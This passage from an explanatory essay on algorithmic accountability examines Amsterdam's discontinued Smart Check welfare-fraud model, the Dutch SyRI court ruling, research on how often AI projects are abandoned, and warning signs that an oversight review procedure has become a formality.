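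A record helps only as far as it is accurate. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not fully reproduce its results or even its split between training and test data. Kroll and colleagues would count that as a failure of procedural regularity.

Judges can also consider more than whether procedures were followed. In 2020 a court in The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts how the court weighed the interest in catching fraud against the right to privacy, found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, and therefore ended the system's use.

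A procedure would have more force with a stopping rule. Before its pilot, Amsterdam could have announced that it would end the project if the model flagged more people than caseworkers did, or if the gap in wrong flags between any two listed groups exceeded a set limit. It would also have needed to fix the number of applications in advance, just as a company should fix its number of tests. The city would then not have had to argue about whether to continue for another year.

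Limits on results can still apply after a system launches. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, points out in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. A city could therefore cap the share of applicants it wrongly investigates, whether a model or a caseworker screens them. This would protect applicants, but it would not settle whether the city should profile them.

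### How often reviews stop a project

No one appears to have counted how often AI impact assessments stop or change a project. The nearest figures are in *To Build or Not to Build?*, for which Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that organisations had abandoned. The organisations dropped 77 of these (85 per cent) only after deployment, and about 5 per cent at the pilot stage, as Amsterdam did. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 cases.

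The database mostly records public scandals, so it misses projects that a review stopped quietly. Chappidi and Singh therefore surveyed practitioners, and 28 of them described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Many of the abandoned projects ended before launch. But ethical concerns figured in only 3 of the 17 cases, while technical and other development problems figured in 14. The survey is small, but it suggests that projects that end early mostly end for reasons other than ethics.

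Public pressure can work, at least on systems that attract it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examined 40 systems that people had campaigned against, and organisations had abandoned 24 of them. We can't tell from any of these figures what share of reviews make a difference. Regulators could find out by requiring organisations to publish how many projects they reviewed, changed, refused and withdrew.

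### Signs of an empty procedure

An outsider who suspects that a procedure has become empty can look for these signs:

1. Reviewers have never refused a project, and no team has withdrawn one.
2. Designs come out of review unchanged.
3. No appeal has ever succeeded.
4. Reviews start after the organisation has signed the contract or fixed the launch date.
5. Favourable claims stay on the public record after later results contradict them.
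6. Summaries of a consultation leave out what the participants asked for.

A lack of refusals means little until there have been many reviews. If a working procedure refuses one project in 20 on average, there is still about a 36 per cent chance that it will refuse none of the first 20. Refusals may also be rare because teams that expect a strict review don't submit their worst ideas. Counting withdrawals and design changes as well as refusals helps to distinguish a working procedure from one that approves everything.

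People may not use an appeals procedure they distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased trust in AI and did not change benefit recipients' basic opposition to it. An auditor can recheck a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. If many are wrong and no appeal has ever succeeded, the appeals procedure isn't working.

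Smart Check does not show the first two signs, since the city changed the design and then dropped the project, but the public record is less reassuring. In the register entry, last changed in September 2025, the city marks the model as out of use but still claims that it treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and picks out applications better than staff can. In Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city presents the Participation Council's "valuable input" on Smart Check as an example for other projects. It mentions that the algorithm was eventually discontinued, but not that the council had asked for this.

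The city abolished the council in January 2024. The City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) explains that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly, and does not connect the abolition to Smart Check. The city promised to prepare a replacement and to consult organisations representing welfare recipients in the meantime.
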